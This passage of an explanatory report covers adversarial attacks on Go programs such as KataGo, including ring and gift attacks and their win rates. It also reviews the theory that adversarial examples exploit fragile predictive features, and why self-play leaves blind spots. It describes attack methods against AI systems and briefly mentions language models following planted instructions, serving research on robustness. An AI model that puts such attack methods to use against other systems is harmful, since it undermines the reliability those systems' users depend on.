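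They then compared activations, the values that the network computes at each layer. Each layer produces parallel grids of values called channels. At layer 26 of about 40, two of the 256 channels stood out across the whole board. The same two stood out when the team compared KataGo with a later version that had trained on ring positions. The difference was fainter when the ring was safe for other reasons, and it disappeared in a control pair in which the ring was open both times. The two versions differed little in the early layers and began to differ clearly only at around layer 21.

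This is good evidence that the network responds to the closed ring itself. The channels' appearance in late layers also fits Wu's account, since numbers need many layers to travel around a large ring, but it would fit almost any account in which the network works out large shapes gradually. Wang and colleagues caution that the channels at layer 26 may result from the error rather than cause it. They compared the channels but did not change them to see whether KataGo's judgment improved.

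Neither test shows that the network counts liberties twice. A network that had learned to treat closed loops as safe would also change its evaluation when someone opened the loop. Varying the number of liberties could separate the two explanations. On Wu's account, the error should shrink when the ring is nearly out of liberties, because doubling a count of 1 still gives a dangerously small number. A network that treats loops as safe would ignore the number. Researchers could also look inside the network for something that tracks the liberty count and check whether it is too high on rings. Wu described the double count as a guess that he had not directly confirmed.

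Earlier, around the middle of its training, the adversary was beating KataGo playing without search by exploiting large groups that mostly weren't rings. KataGo's network therefore misjudges the liberties of large groups more generally, not just rings. Rings seem to be the case where the error is large and lasting enough to survive a search.

### Other programs

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are superhuman Go programs built independently of KataGo. Wang and colleagues played their adversary against both without further training, and it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network throughout, so its predictions were often wrong. Even the lower win rate, 3.5%, is high for an adversary that otherwise plays like a beginner, since a player who won that often against the world's top-ranked human would be among the 250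 best in the world.

Wu also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on ring positions and found that all three misjudged them badly. He suspected that the adversary won less often against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo mainly because it had trained only against KataGo, and that an adversary trained against either of them would also win consistently.

People can also carry out the attack. A Go expert on Wang's team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program available on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat virtually anyone. The same player beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Since a person can learn the attack from examples and adapt it to a new opponent, it does not depend on an exact arrangement of stones,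 unlike the noise pattern that makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

All of these programs used convolutional networks and learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, so transfer alone cannot show which of these shared properties caused the vulnerability. Separating the two required changing one while keeping the other.

### Replacing the convolutional network

The natural replacement is a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its main operation, attention, lets the network combine information from any two points on the board within a single layer, so it does not have to pass that information from neighbor to neighbor. When Wu proposed his hypothesis, he said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better on rings.

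In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju and colleagues trained two ten-block networks on the same million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other used attention in three of its blocks. Each network then played Wang's adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings in which a ring was already on the board. The attack succeeded against the convolutional network in 70% of games and against the network with attention in 24%.

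The mixed network also predicted more accurately who would own the stones at the end of the game. On a scale where 1 means Black and −1 means White, its mean squared error in these positions was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. However, a network that answered 0 for every point would have an error of 1. So attention changed the network's predictions about rings from confidently wrong to roughly uninformative, at least on average.

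The two networks learned from the same games, so the comparison is good evidence that architecture affects how badly a network misjudges rings. But the adversary had trained against a convolutional network and never against the mixed one, so the 24% measures how well an old attack carries over and doesn't show what an attacker trained against the mixed network could achieve.

Tseng and colleagues tested this more decisively by training a Go program with a 16-layer vision transformer, a type of transformer made for images, in place of a convolutional backbone. It learned entirely from games against itself, so it could not have picked up the error by copying a convolutional program. They estimate that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

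The original adversary, which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this program at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new program, and it won 78% of games even at 65,536 visits. It again won by capturing rings, this time on crowded boards and with smaller groups inside the ring. A human expert could reproduce this attack too.

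Convolution is therefore not necessary for the ring failure, since a network that learned from scratch and had no need to pass numbers between neighbors failed in the same way. The jump from 2.5% to 78% also shows that results from an old attack are a poor guide to how vulnerable a new network is, although the two figures come from different amounts of search. The mixed network might well do much worse against an adversary trained to beat it.

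The result is compatible with a version of Wu's idea. Attention can connect distant points, but it does not by itself determine which stones belong to the same group. That depends on the chain of stones between them, which the network still has to work out over several layers. A transformer could therefore learn its own shortcut that works for nearly every group in training but fails on rings. The experiment tested only how the program plays, not how it computes, so it is unknown whether any such shortcut is also a double count.

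Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem. The sixteen layers in theirs may be too few to trace a long ring. Their program was also weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search, so further training might have reduced its trouble with rings. But KataGo, which is stronger and deeper, had the same trouble.

With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own blind spots may never have to correct them. But the experiment by Ju and colleagues suggests that self-play is not the whole explanation, because their convolutional network learned from human games and still misjudged rings. Some of its losses may be due to weak play, but its error of 2.58 in judging who owned the stones is harder to explain that way. Large rings almost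 never occur in either human or self-play games.

The convolution hypothesis doesn't extend well to other domains either. Language models are transformers, so convolution cannot explain why they follow planted instructions. In vision, some of the studies that Tseng and colleagues review found transformers modestly more robust than convolutional networks, while others disputed this. One found transformers easier to fool by altering a patch of the picture. Architecture seems to affect which attacks work best and how hard they are to find, but changing it has not removed the vulnerability in Go or vision.

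### The exploit in 2026

KataGo's training has included ring positions since December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but new adversaries still beat KataGo. Tseng and colleagues trained one that captured larger, more elongated rings and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo at 65,536 visits.

They also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, but did less well against deeper search. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, playing as if it could then capture one back. The rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. This happens even though KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. No theory about counting liberties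 around a ring explains this failure, so even within Go the hypothesis explains only some of the failures.

In August 2026 Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by pretending to be incompetent, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He said that researchers had set a very weak AI against a strong one, and that humans then found they could beat strong programs the same way, even after giving them a nine-stone handicap. He called this a bug rather than a win by real strength, but said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it at the time.

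Ke did not mention rings, but the weak AI and the nine stones closely match the work of Wang and colleagues, so he was probably describing the same attack. His remarks suggest that strong players still regard it as usable in 2026. He gave no win rate and did not say which program or version he meant, so his remarks do not show how often the attack succeeds.

His explanation, that messy, innocent-looking play confuses the program, is at best half right. KataGo loses because it misjudges a particular kind of position, which bad moves help the attacker set up. Wang and colleagues tested several simple kinds of silly play against KataGo, including random moves, moves around the edge and copying KataGo's moves in mirror image, and none worked well once KataGo had even 4 visits.

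Shin Jin-seo's win over KataGo in July 2026 is a different matter because he had a two-stone head start and KataGo's computation was restricted. After the second game, 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that this was the first time a professional had beaten the program in an official game. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the value of the head start at about 17 points. For the deciding game, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) gives Shin's initial lead as 18.5 points and his initial chance of winning as 99%. KataGo had a short time limit and could not compute while Shin was thinking.

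Even so, he lost the first game. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports that KataGo's unexpected early play upset his preparation and that KataGo then punished a slight mistake at move 90. He won the next two games by 4.5 and 11.5 points. Both margins were smaller than his starting lead, so KataGo outplayed him even in the games he won.

Shin's plan was also nearly the opposite of the ring attack. He avoided fights and tried to hold his lead, whereas a player using the ring attack gives up a large lead to bring about one fight that KataGo will misjudge. Shin came closest to a known weakness in the second game, when he chose the Flying Dagger, a complicated opening sequence. Wang's team had mentioned it in the same discussion as Wu, as an old blind spot of Go programs that developers had already dealt with. Shin played it because it settles a large part of the board early, which left KataGo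 less room to come back.

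## Predictive features that small changes can reverse

If Wu is right, KataGo counts liberties by a rule that works in nearly every game but fails on the shapes its attacker builds. The best-known theory of adversarial examples in vision is similar. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the right label but that a tiny change can reverse. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it learns these patterns along with the ones people notice, such as ears and tails. On this account, the noise that makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon replaces faint patterns typical of pandas with faint patterns typical of gibbons.

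### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 over the ordinary distribution $D$. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ \ge\ \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0.$$

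It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has altered every input to make it as misleading as possible. With $A(x)$ again standing for the inputs an attacker could turn $x$ into, this means

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{x'\in A(x)} y\,f(x')\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0.$$

A useful feature is non-robust if the attack drives this average below zero, so that the feature now points toward the wrong class.

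In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. Training gives weight to any useful feature, whether or not it is robustly useful, unless the developer includes an attacker in the process, as in adversarial training.

### An example with exact numbers

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial dataset in which the most accurate feature is also very fragile. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input contains one strong clue and $d$ weak ones. The strong clue equals $y$ with probability 0.95 and $-y$ otherwise. Each weak clue is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

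Take $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 2/\sqrt d = 0.02$. A single weak clue has the right sign only about 50.8% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. But the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.02\,y$ and a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt d = 0.01$, so the chance that it has the right sign is

$$\Phi(\eta\sqrt d) = \Phi(2) \approx 97.7\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let an attacker shift every weak clue by $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.04$ toward the wrong label. Each clue varies by about 1 anyway, so nobody looking at a single clue would notice. The average, however, moves by the full 0.04, and its accuracy becomes

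$$\Phi\big((\eta-\varepsilon)\sqrt d\big) = \Phi(-2) \approx 2.3\%.$$

The strong clue is unaffected, because a shift of 0.04 cannot turn $+1$ into $-1$. It is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. (Tsipras and colleagues use a slightly larger $\eta$, of at least $3/\sqrt d$, which takes the average from above 99% to below 1%.)

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a formula that covers any feature of this additive kind. If $f(x)=\sum_i a_i x_i$ and the attacker can shift each input by at most $\varepsilon$, then, leaving out the scaling,

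$$\text{robust usefulness} = \text{usefulness} - \varepsilon\sum_i |a_i|.$$

For the average, each weight is $1/d$ and the weights sum to 1, so usefulness falls from $\eta$ to $\eta-\varepsilon=-\eta$.

More data would not help here. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an error rate of at most $\delta$ on ordinary inputs has an accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$ under this attack, where $p$ is the reliability of the strong clue. With $p=0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack. An attacked input with a correct strong clue looks exactly like an ordinary input of the other class with a wrong strong clue, so a classifier that gets the ordinary input right must get the attacked one wrong. Adversarial training leads to a classifier that uses only the strong clue and is therefore 95% accurate on both ordinary and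 attacked inputs.

### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

An artificial dataset shows only that such features are possible. Ilyas and colleagues looked for them in real photographs, using the CIFAR-10 training pictures and an ordinary classifier. For each picture, they chose another class, altered the picture slightly until the classifier put it in that class, and changed the label to match. A typical color value changed by about 2 brightness levels out of 255. They then trained a new network on only these altered pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with their true labels.

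To a person, this training set looks mislabeled. Ilyas and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment, each on CIFAR-10 and on a set of ImageNet pictures sorted into nine broad groups of animals. In the first version, the new class was random, so what a person sees is nearly useless for predicting the label. In the second, it was always the next class on a fixed list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every deer "dog". A network that learned from the visible content in the second version would call ordinary cats deer and get almost nothing right.

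| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered toward a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered toward the next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The network must have learned something true about cats from pictures of other things, and it could only have learned this from the small alterations.

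The other main experiment instead tried to filter out the fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues started with an adversarially trained network, which presumably relied on robust features. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and altered it until the network's last layer before the output responded to both pictures in the same way. They gave the altered picture the training picture's label, then trained a new network on the altered pictures without adversarial training. As a control, they built another set using the features of an ordinarily trained network.

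| CIFAR-10 network | No attack | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, filtered pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, control pictures | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The stronger attack allows changes of the same size as in the relabeling experiment, and the weaker one allows half that.

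### Why a flaw of fit is not enough

A new network trained on the relabeled pictures does better than guessing on ordinary pictures. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, use this result to argue that adversarial examples are not only flaws of fit, as many researchers had treated them. Flaws of fit come from accidents in the training sample or in how one network happened to turn out. If the relabeled pictures carried only the accidents of the network that helped make them, a new network would learn those accidents and do no better than guessing on ordinary pictures. The argument is strong because a pattern that works on thousands of pictures no network has trained on is not an accident of the training set.

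In the filtering experiment, training on the filtered pictures instead of the originals raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. The network's design and training procedure stayed the same, so the data must matter too.

The theory also explains transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool others. Networks trained on similar pictures should learn similar fragile features, even if their designs differ. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues relabeled pictures with the help of a network called ResNet-50, then trained networks of five designs on them. The better a design learned from those pictures, the more often adversarial examples made for ResNet-50 also fooled a normally trained network of that design.

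The relabeling result has held up in two later studies. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy with random classes and 33.4% with the fixed list. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) used random classes on five sets of medical images and got better accuracy than guessing on all five. On tissue slides, a network trained only on relabeled images reached 59%, where guessing gives 11%.

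### Leaks, errors and bugs

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the alterations to the relabeled pictures carry faint traces of robust features as well as fragile ones. These traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy in the random version. Engstrom and colleagues had designed the fixed-list version partly to deal with this problem. In that version, the robust features point strongly toward the wrong class, and a faint trace could not outweigh them. The fixed-list version's 43.7% accuracy is therefore better evidence than the random version's 63.3%, although it is lower.

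*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn to classify ordinary pictures from a training set of unaltered pictures in which every label is wrong, so the original result is a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues reply with the example of a model that mistakes a horse on grass for a frog because it associates green with frogs. A second network that trains on this mistake learns the same association, which is somewhat useful. That seems a fair answer, since a network can learn from errors only if they come from something predictive, and the theory holds that adversarial errors do.

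Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made the most damaging objection by constructing adversarial examples that don't fit the theory. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10 and searched for changes that pushed the target network toward the wrong class while keeping the other ten on the right one. These attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks of the same size. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-list experiment with these attacks, the new network also failed to learn to classify ordinary pictures, getting 2.5% right, compared with 23.7% with ordinary attacks.

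Nakkiran also built a dataset in which small changes can't reverse any predictive feature. The pictures are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule sorts the pictures correctly even after a change of 0.9 to every pixel. But a network trained until it has memorized the wrong labels changes its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. The network is robust if training stops after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability comes entirely from a flaw in how the network fits the data.

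Engstrom and colleagues accept all this. They say their claim was that many adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, and that fixing bugs will not remove those. They add that Nakkiran's examples fit their account of transfer, since the attacks that networks learned nothing from were also the ones that didn't transfer to other networks.

Crawford and colleagues measured how often attacks exploit bugs and how often they exploit features. They trained four extra copies of each network from different random starting values and checked whether an attack on the original also changed the copies' answers. If the copies' answers barely changed, they counted the attack as a bug. When the attacker could change each color value by up to 3 levels out of 255, about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were bugs. The share fell to 14.5% at 5 levels and 0.2% at 8, where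 almost all successful attacks used features.

The two kinds also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for parameters whose error stays low when they shift slightly, cut the share of bugs at 3 levels from 40% to 16%. The average change needed to manipulate a feature stayed at about 3 levels with this method, while adversarial training raised it to about 13. Because sharpness-aware minimization reduced one weakness and left the other alone, there is good evidence that they have different mechanisms. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another possible mechanism, interference between features that share neurons.

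### Features that only some training methods find

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features are less consistently useful across training methods than robust ones. Besides ordinary training with labels, they tested three methods that use no labels: matching different crops of the same picture, filling in missing patches and removing noise. They trained networks with each method on pictures that contained either robust or non-robust features, then added a simple classifier on top. They scored each network as a fraction of what the same method achieves on natural pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across all methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Attacks also transferred poorly between training methods, though they transferred well between network designs trained with labels.

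Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to one way of training, which may be too strong. A method without labels mostly learns to represent what is visible, and the visible content of these pictures is unrelated to their labels, so low scores are unsurprising. A pattern can predict a label very well and still be of little use for filling in a missing patch. But the result does undercut the idea that any network will learn fragile features just because the images contain them, since what a network learns also depends on its training objective.

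Their other finding, that networks trained on filtered pictures lost most of their apparent robustness under stronger attacks, is harder to rebut. Crawford and colleagues found the same. With changes of up to 8 levels, an adversarially trained network got 61.6% of pictures right, compared with 2.0% for one trained on filtered pictures. They expected bugs to explain the gap, but most of the successful attacks at that size used features. Their explanation is that robust features are themselves built from many fragile ones, so a network trained on filtered pictures without an attacker can rely on the fragile parts again. Filtering the data therefore can't replace adversarial training, and the earlier 48.2% overstates how much of the problem comes from the data alone.

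### Beyond tiny changes

In another comment that Engstrom and colleagues answer, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued that the field was studying too narrow a kind of robustness. They showed that a network can classify pictures using only the finest detail, which looks meaningless to people. Anyone who deploys a classifier has to worry about distribution shift, where inputs differ from the training data, and most such differences are not tiny perturbations chosen by an attacker. Engstrom and colleagues agree that tiny perturbations are a very small part of what a network should withstand.

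The medical pictures offer some evidence that the two problems are connected. Mouton and colleagues tested their networks on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded versions of the same pictures. On retinal scans, an ordinary network fell from 82.9% to 27.7%, while an adversarially trained one started lower, at 72.6%, but fell only to 60.9%. The second network had trained only against tiny perturbations, so giving up fragile features seems to have helped with changes that no attacker chose. The pattern held in four of the five sets of pictures. The degradations were artificial, and Mouton and colleagues did not try training on them directly, which might have narrowed the gap.

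Fragile features can also mislead a network on unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that on 4% to 5% of ImageNet test pictures, an ordinary network is wrong and a mildly adversarially trained one is right. Removing fine detail corrected the ordinary network's answer on 31.8% of these pictures. Cropping 2% off the edges removed about a third of the pictures from this group, but about as many others entered it.

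Zhang and colleagues infer that fine detail interferes with the right answer. However, they selected the pictures because the ordinary network got them wrong, so its score started at zero and no change could lower it. One would also expect turnover after cropping if the pictures were borderline and their answers changed easily. The study shows that relying on fragile features causes errors even without an attacker, but it is weaker evidence that "jammers" are a distinct phenomenon.

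### Whether people use the same features

If the faint patterns are part of what cats look like, it is odd that people don't see them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, suggests that human eyesight may be too coarse to detect them, or that people cannot take in fine patterns spread across a whole picture.

People may also be slightly sensitive to these features. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), participants saw two versions of the same photograph, for example an omelet, with tiny changes that pushed networks toward a different class in each version. They had unlimited time to say which looked more like a cat. When the changes were at most 2 levels out of 255, participants picked the version that the networks would pick in 52% of cases,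 where guessing would give 50%. A network not used to make the pictures did so in 85.3% of cases. The human effect is small but statistically reliable, and it grew as the changes grew. Participants' choices also depended on which class the question named, so they were not just picking the more distorted picture.

Earlier studies used more visible manipulations and had mixed results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict how a machine will label these images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* finds that the agreement drops almost to chance under tighter controls, and attributes much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses from color and other superficial cues. That objection applies less to the 52% result, because the changes were too small to give participants much to base a guess on. The result fits the theory fairly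 well, since the perturbations seem to contain real information about the class that networks rely on heavily and people hardly use.

### Text classifiers and planted instructions

The definition of a non-robust feature also applies to the text classifiers that Howe and colleagues attacked. Adding a string to the end of an email is not a small change in the way that a faint pattern is, but it meets the definition's requirement that the right answer stay the same. One could also repeat the relabeling experiment with text by attaching strings that make a model classify ordinary emails as spam, labeling those emails as spam, training a new model on them and testing whether it recognizes real spam. Howe and colleagues did not test this, so their results are only indirect evidence about the theory.

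Ordinary accuracy after adversarial training is an indirect test of whether attacks reverse predictive features, because a classifier that stops using such features should lose some accuracy. Adversarial training lowered image classifiers' accuracy by about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and by between 2 and 12 points on the medical sets. Howe and colleagues' language models usually lost none. This is weak evidence that the strings mostly did not work by reversing features the models needed. Some of the tasks were so easy that the models could stop using a predictive feature without a visible drop in accuracy, and Ilyas and colleagues describe datasets on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

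Transfer between models supports this explanation a little more. Prompt injections that succeed against the most resistant model often succeed against the others too, as we would expect if the models had learned something in common. But what they share need not be fragile or faint, because a planted instruction doesn't work by slightly disturbing a feature.

### The liberty count

Wu's liberty count is useful in the technical sense because it indicates which groups are in danger in nearly every game. Whether it is also non-robust depends on which changes $A(x)$ includes, and Tsipras and colleagues note that the right choice differs between domains.

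Suppose the attacker may add or move one or two stones, as long as this doesn't change which groups can survive. The liberty count is then a robust feature, because the definition averages over ordinary positions. Large rings in real danger are so rare that hardly any ordinary position is one or two stones away from one, and in all the rest the count stays right whatever the attacker does. Wang and colleagues' matched positions, with the ring closed or open, do differ by such a change, and it changed KataGo's judgment. Image classifiers are much less robust by this standard, because nearly every ordinary picture has a tiny change that defeats them.

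Suppose instead that the attacker may bring about any position that a hundred legal moves can reach. Many openings can then lead to rings, but the definition is no longer informative. It holds the label $y$ fixed while the input changes, which is reasonable in vision because a picture of a cat still shows a cat after an imperceptible change. In Go, a group that was safe may be dead a hundred moves later. The definition would therefore have to include only positions where the right answer is unchanged, and finding them requires close to perfect play. Even with that restriction, almost any rule short of perfect play will fail somewhere in so large a set, so nearly every feature a Go program uses would count as non-robust.

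Critics had already complained that the definition was too loose in vision. Goh shows that a robust, useful feature mixed with a fragile, useless one meets the definition, even though neither is both fragile and useful. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features by this standard. Engstrom and colleagues answer that their experiments show more than that the definition is met. If the attack had only disturbed the useless part of a mixture, the fixed-list network would have linked the useful part to the wrong class and failed on ordinary pictures. The experiments therefore make up for the loose definition in vision, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues ran a comparable experiment in Go, such as training a new network on KataGo's mistaken judgments of rings and testing how well it judges ordinary groups.

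The mechanism doesn't carry over to Go either. In the Gaussian example, the attacker succeeds by shifting 10,000 clues at once, each by an amount too small to notice. A point on a Go board is black, white or empty, and the attacker can fill only one per turn. But training rewarded the network for relying on the liberty count for the same reason it rewards reliance on fragile patterns in photographs. Both give the right answer on ordinary inputs, so the network had little reason to learn anything better. The weakness is present in nearly every photograph an image network trains on, whereas in Go it appears only in positions that the network almost never meets.

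## Training that rarely meets the states an adversary seeks

KataGo almost never encountered a large ring of stones in danger during training, which may be enough to explain why it misjudges such rings. Training adjusts a network to do well on the situations it encounters, and common situations count for more than rare ones. A mistake that occurs only in rare situations therefore does almost no harm until an opponent learns to create them. If this explanation is right, the problem is that training poorly covered the situations an adversary could create.

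### What a rare error costs

Suppose a Go program plays an equally strong opponent and would win half its games, except that it always loses when a large ring comes under attack. If that happens in 0.1% of games, its win rate is

$$0.999\times 0.5 + 0.001\times 0 = 49.95\%.$$

The flaw lowers the win rate by 0.05 percentage points, or about a third of a point on the Elo rating scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games. A developer would have to play roughly 4 million games for a drop that small to be twice the statistical error. But an opponent who can bring about the ring in every game will always win.

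Wu estimates that large rings in real danger are rarer than that, so the true harm may be even smaller. He adds that a notable case comes up among top professionals only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

The same arithmetic gives a general bound. Let $d_{\text{train}}(s)$ be how often situation $s$ comes up in training and $d_{\text{adv}}(s)$ how often it comes up against the adversary. If $L(s)$ is the loss there, then

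$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{adv}}[L]\ \le\ C\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[L],\qquad C=\max_s \frac{d_{\text{adv}}(s)}{d_{\text{train}}(s)}.$$

In the example, the adversary makes the ring 1,000 times as common, so $C$ is 1,000 and the average loss of 0.05 points can grow to 50 points, which is the program's whole win rate. If the adversary can reach a situation that never comes up in training, $C$ is infinite, and a low average loss in training doesn't guarantee a low loss against the adversary.

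### Why self-play leaves gaps

In theory, a program can learn perfect, unexploitable Go by playing itself if it learns from every position, including those that only a bad move leads to. The rules forbid repeating a position, so every game ends, and the program can learn backward from the end. Once it plays the last moves of every possible game correctly, it can learn from the results which of the moves before them were right, and so on back to the empty board. In practice, self-play visits a tiny fraction of positions, clustered around the moves that the current program prefers.

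Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove a related result about learning from a fixed set of recorded games. Data that cover a single good strategy can be enough when there is only one decision-maker, but not in a two-player zero-sum game, even if that strategy is perfect play by both sides. The data must also cover what happens when either player departs from the strategy and the other sticks to it. For example, if both players open the same way in every recorded game and always draw, the records don't show whether a different opening would have won. Self-play gathers new games, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but once the two copies settle into a way of playing, their games have the same gap.

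The copies also share their blind spots. If the network rates a ring as safe, the copy that owns the ring doesn't defend it, and the other copy is unlikely to attack it. The ring survives, the result agrees with the network's estimate, and training reinforces the estimate. The estimate may even be accurate by the standard that training applies, because the value output learns to predict how games between copies end. It can still be badly wrong in games against an opponent who attacks rings.

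This makes useful examples even rarer than rings. Suppose a vulnerable ring appears in one game in 1,000, and the other copy happens to attack it properly in one of every 50 such games (an invented figure). Then only one game in 50,000 contradicts the network's evaluation.

Two results from Tseng and colleagues fit this account. In one experiment, they started an adversary as a copy of the KataGo network it was supposed to beat, rather than from random parameters or an earlier adversary. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other adversaries had clearly improved. It might have improved eventually, but playing like KataGo seems to be a poor starting point for finding KataGo's mistakes. They also found that their transformer program became vulnerable to ring attacks early in its self-play training, and that more training made it both stronger and more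 vulnerable. The same happened to a small convolutional program they trained for comparison.

Playing strength in games also need not be transitive. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained, and that adversary beats KataGo. Rock-paper-scissors shows how such a cycle can keep self-play from making a program less exploitable. If each new version trains only to beat the last one, a program that starts with rock moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Every version beats its predecessor, but exploitability stays at 1.

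A classical remedy, called fictitious play, is to train against the average of all past versions. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy then converges to an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. Perfect play in Go, by contrast, never requires randomness, so a good enough program could in principle escape the cycle by always choosing the right move. But self-play doesn't train it to do so as long as its only opponent is a copy that never attacks rings.

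### Adding the missing positions

KataGo's developers have long known that self-play misses important positions. About 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from custom positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches. Some of these come from the Flying Dagger, the opening sequence that Shin Jin-seo later used. Adding them by hand corrected KataGo's old blind spot in that opening.

Tseng and colleagues didn't have the custom positions when they trained their transformer program. In one of its games against professionals, Ryan Li played the Flying Dagger, gained a large early advantage when the program misplayed it, and won. Li agreed to avoid the sequence in a second game, which the program won. These are only two games with a different type of network, but a weakness that went away when developers added the positions reappeared in a program trained without them.

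From December 2022, KataGo also started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written ring positions. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more arrangements that KataGo misjudged. Within two months, Wu saw the network's evaluations of many of these positions change dramatically. He argued that such a small share could have made so much difference only if rings had been much rarer in ordinary self-play. This is good evidence for the coverage explanation, because the new starting positions specifically targeted rings and changed how the network judged them.

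It didn't make KataGo robust, as the results of successive adversaries show:

| KataGo version | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before ring training | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Ring attack with a fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
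| May 2024 | Larger, elongated ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Larger, elongated ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The gift attack gets KataGo to give away two stones. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this attack and from the ring attack with the fixed inner shape to its training. By May, the ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack's from 91% to 0%.

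Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 ring adversary further against the May 2024 version of KataGo. This took 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), less than 1% of the computation that had gone into KataGo by then, or about 9% if all of the adversary's earlier training is counted. The result was the larger ring in the table. It also works against older versions of KataGo, so the weakness existed before the added positions, which failed to remove it.

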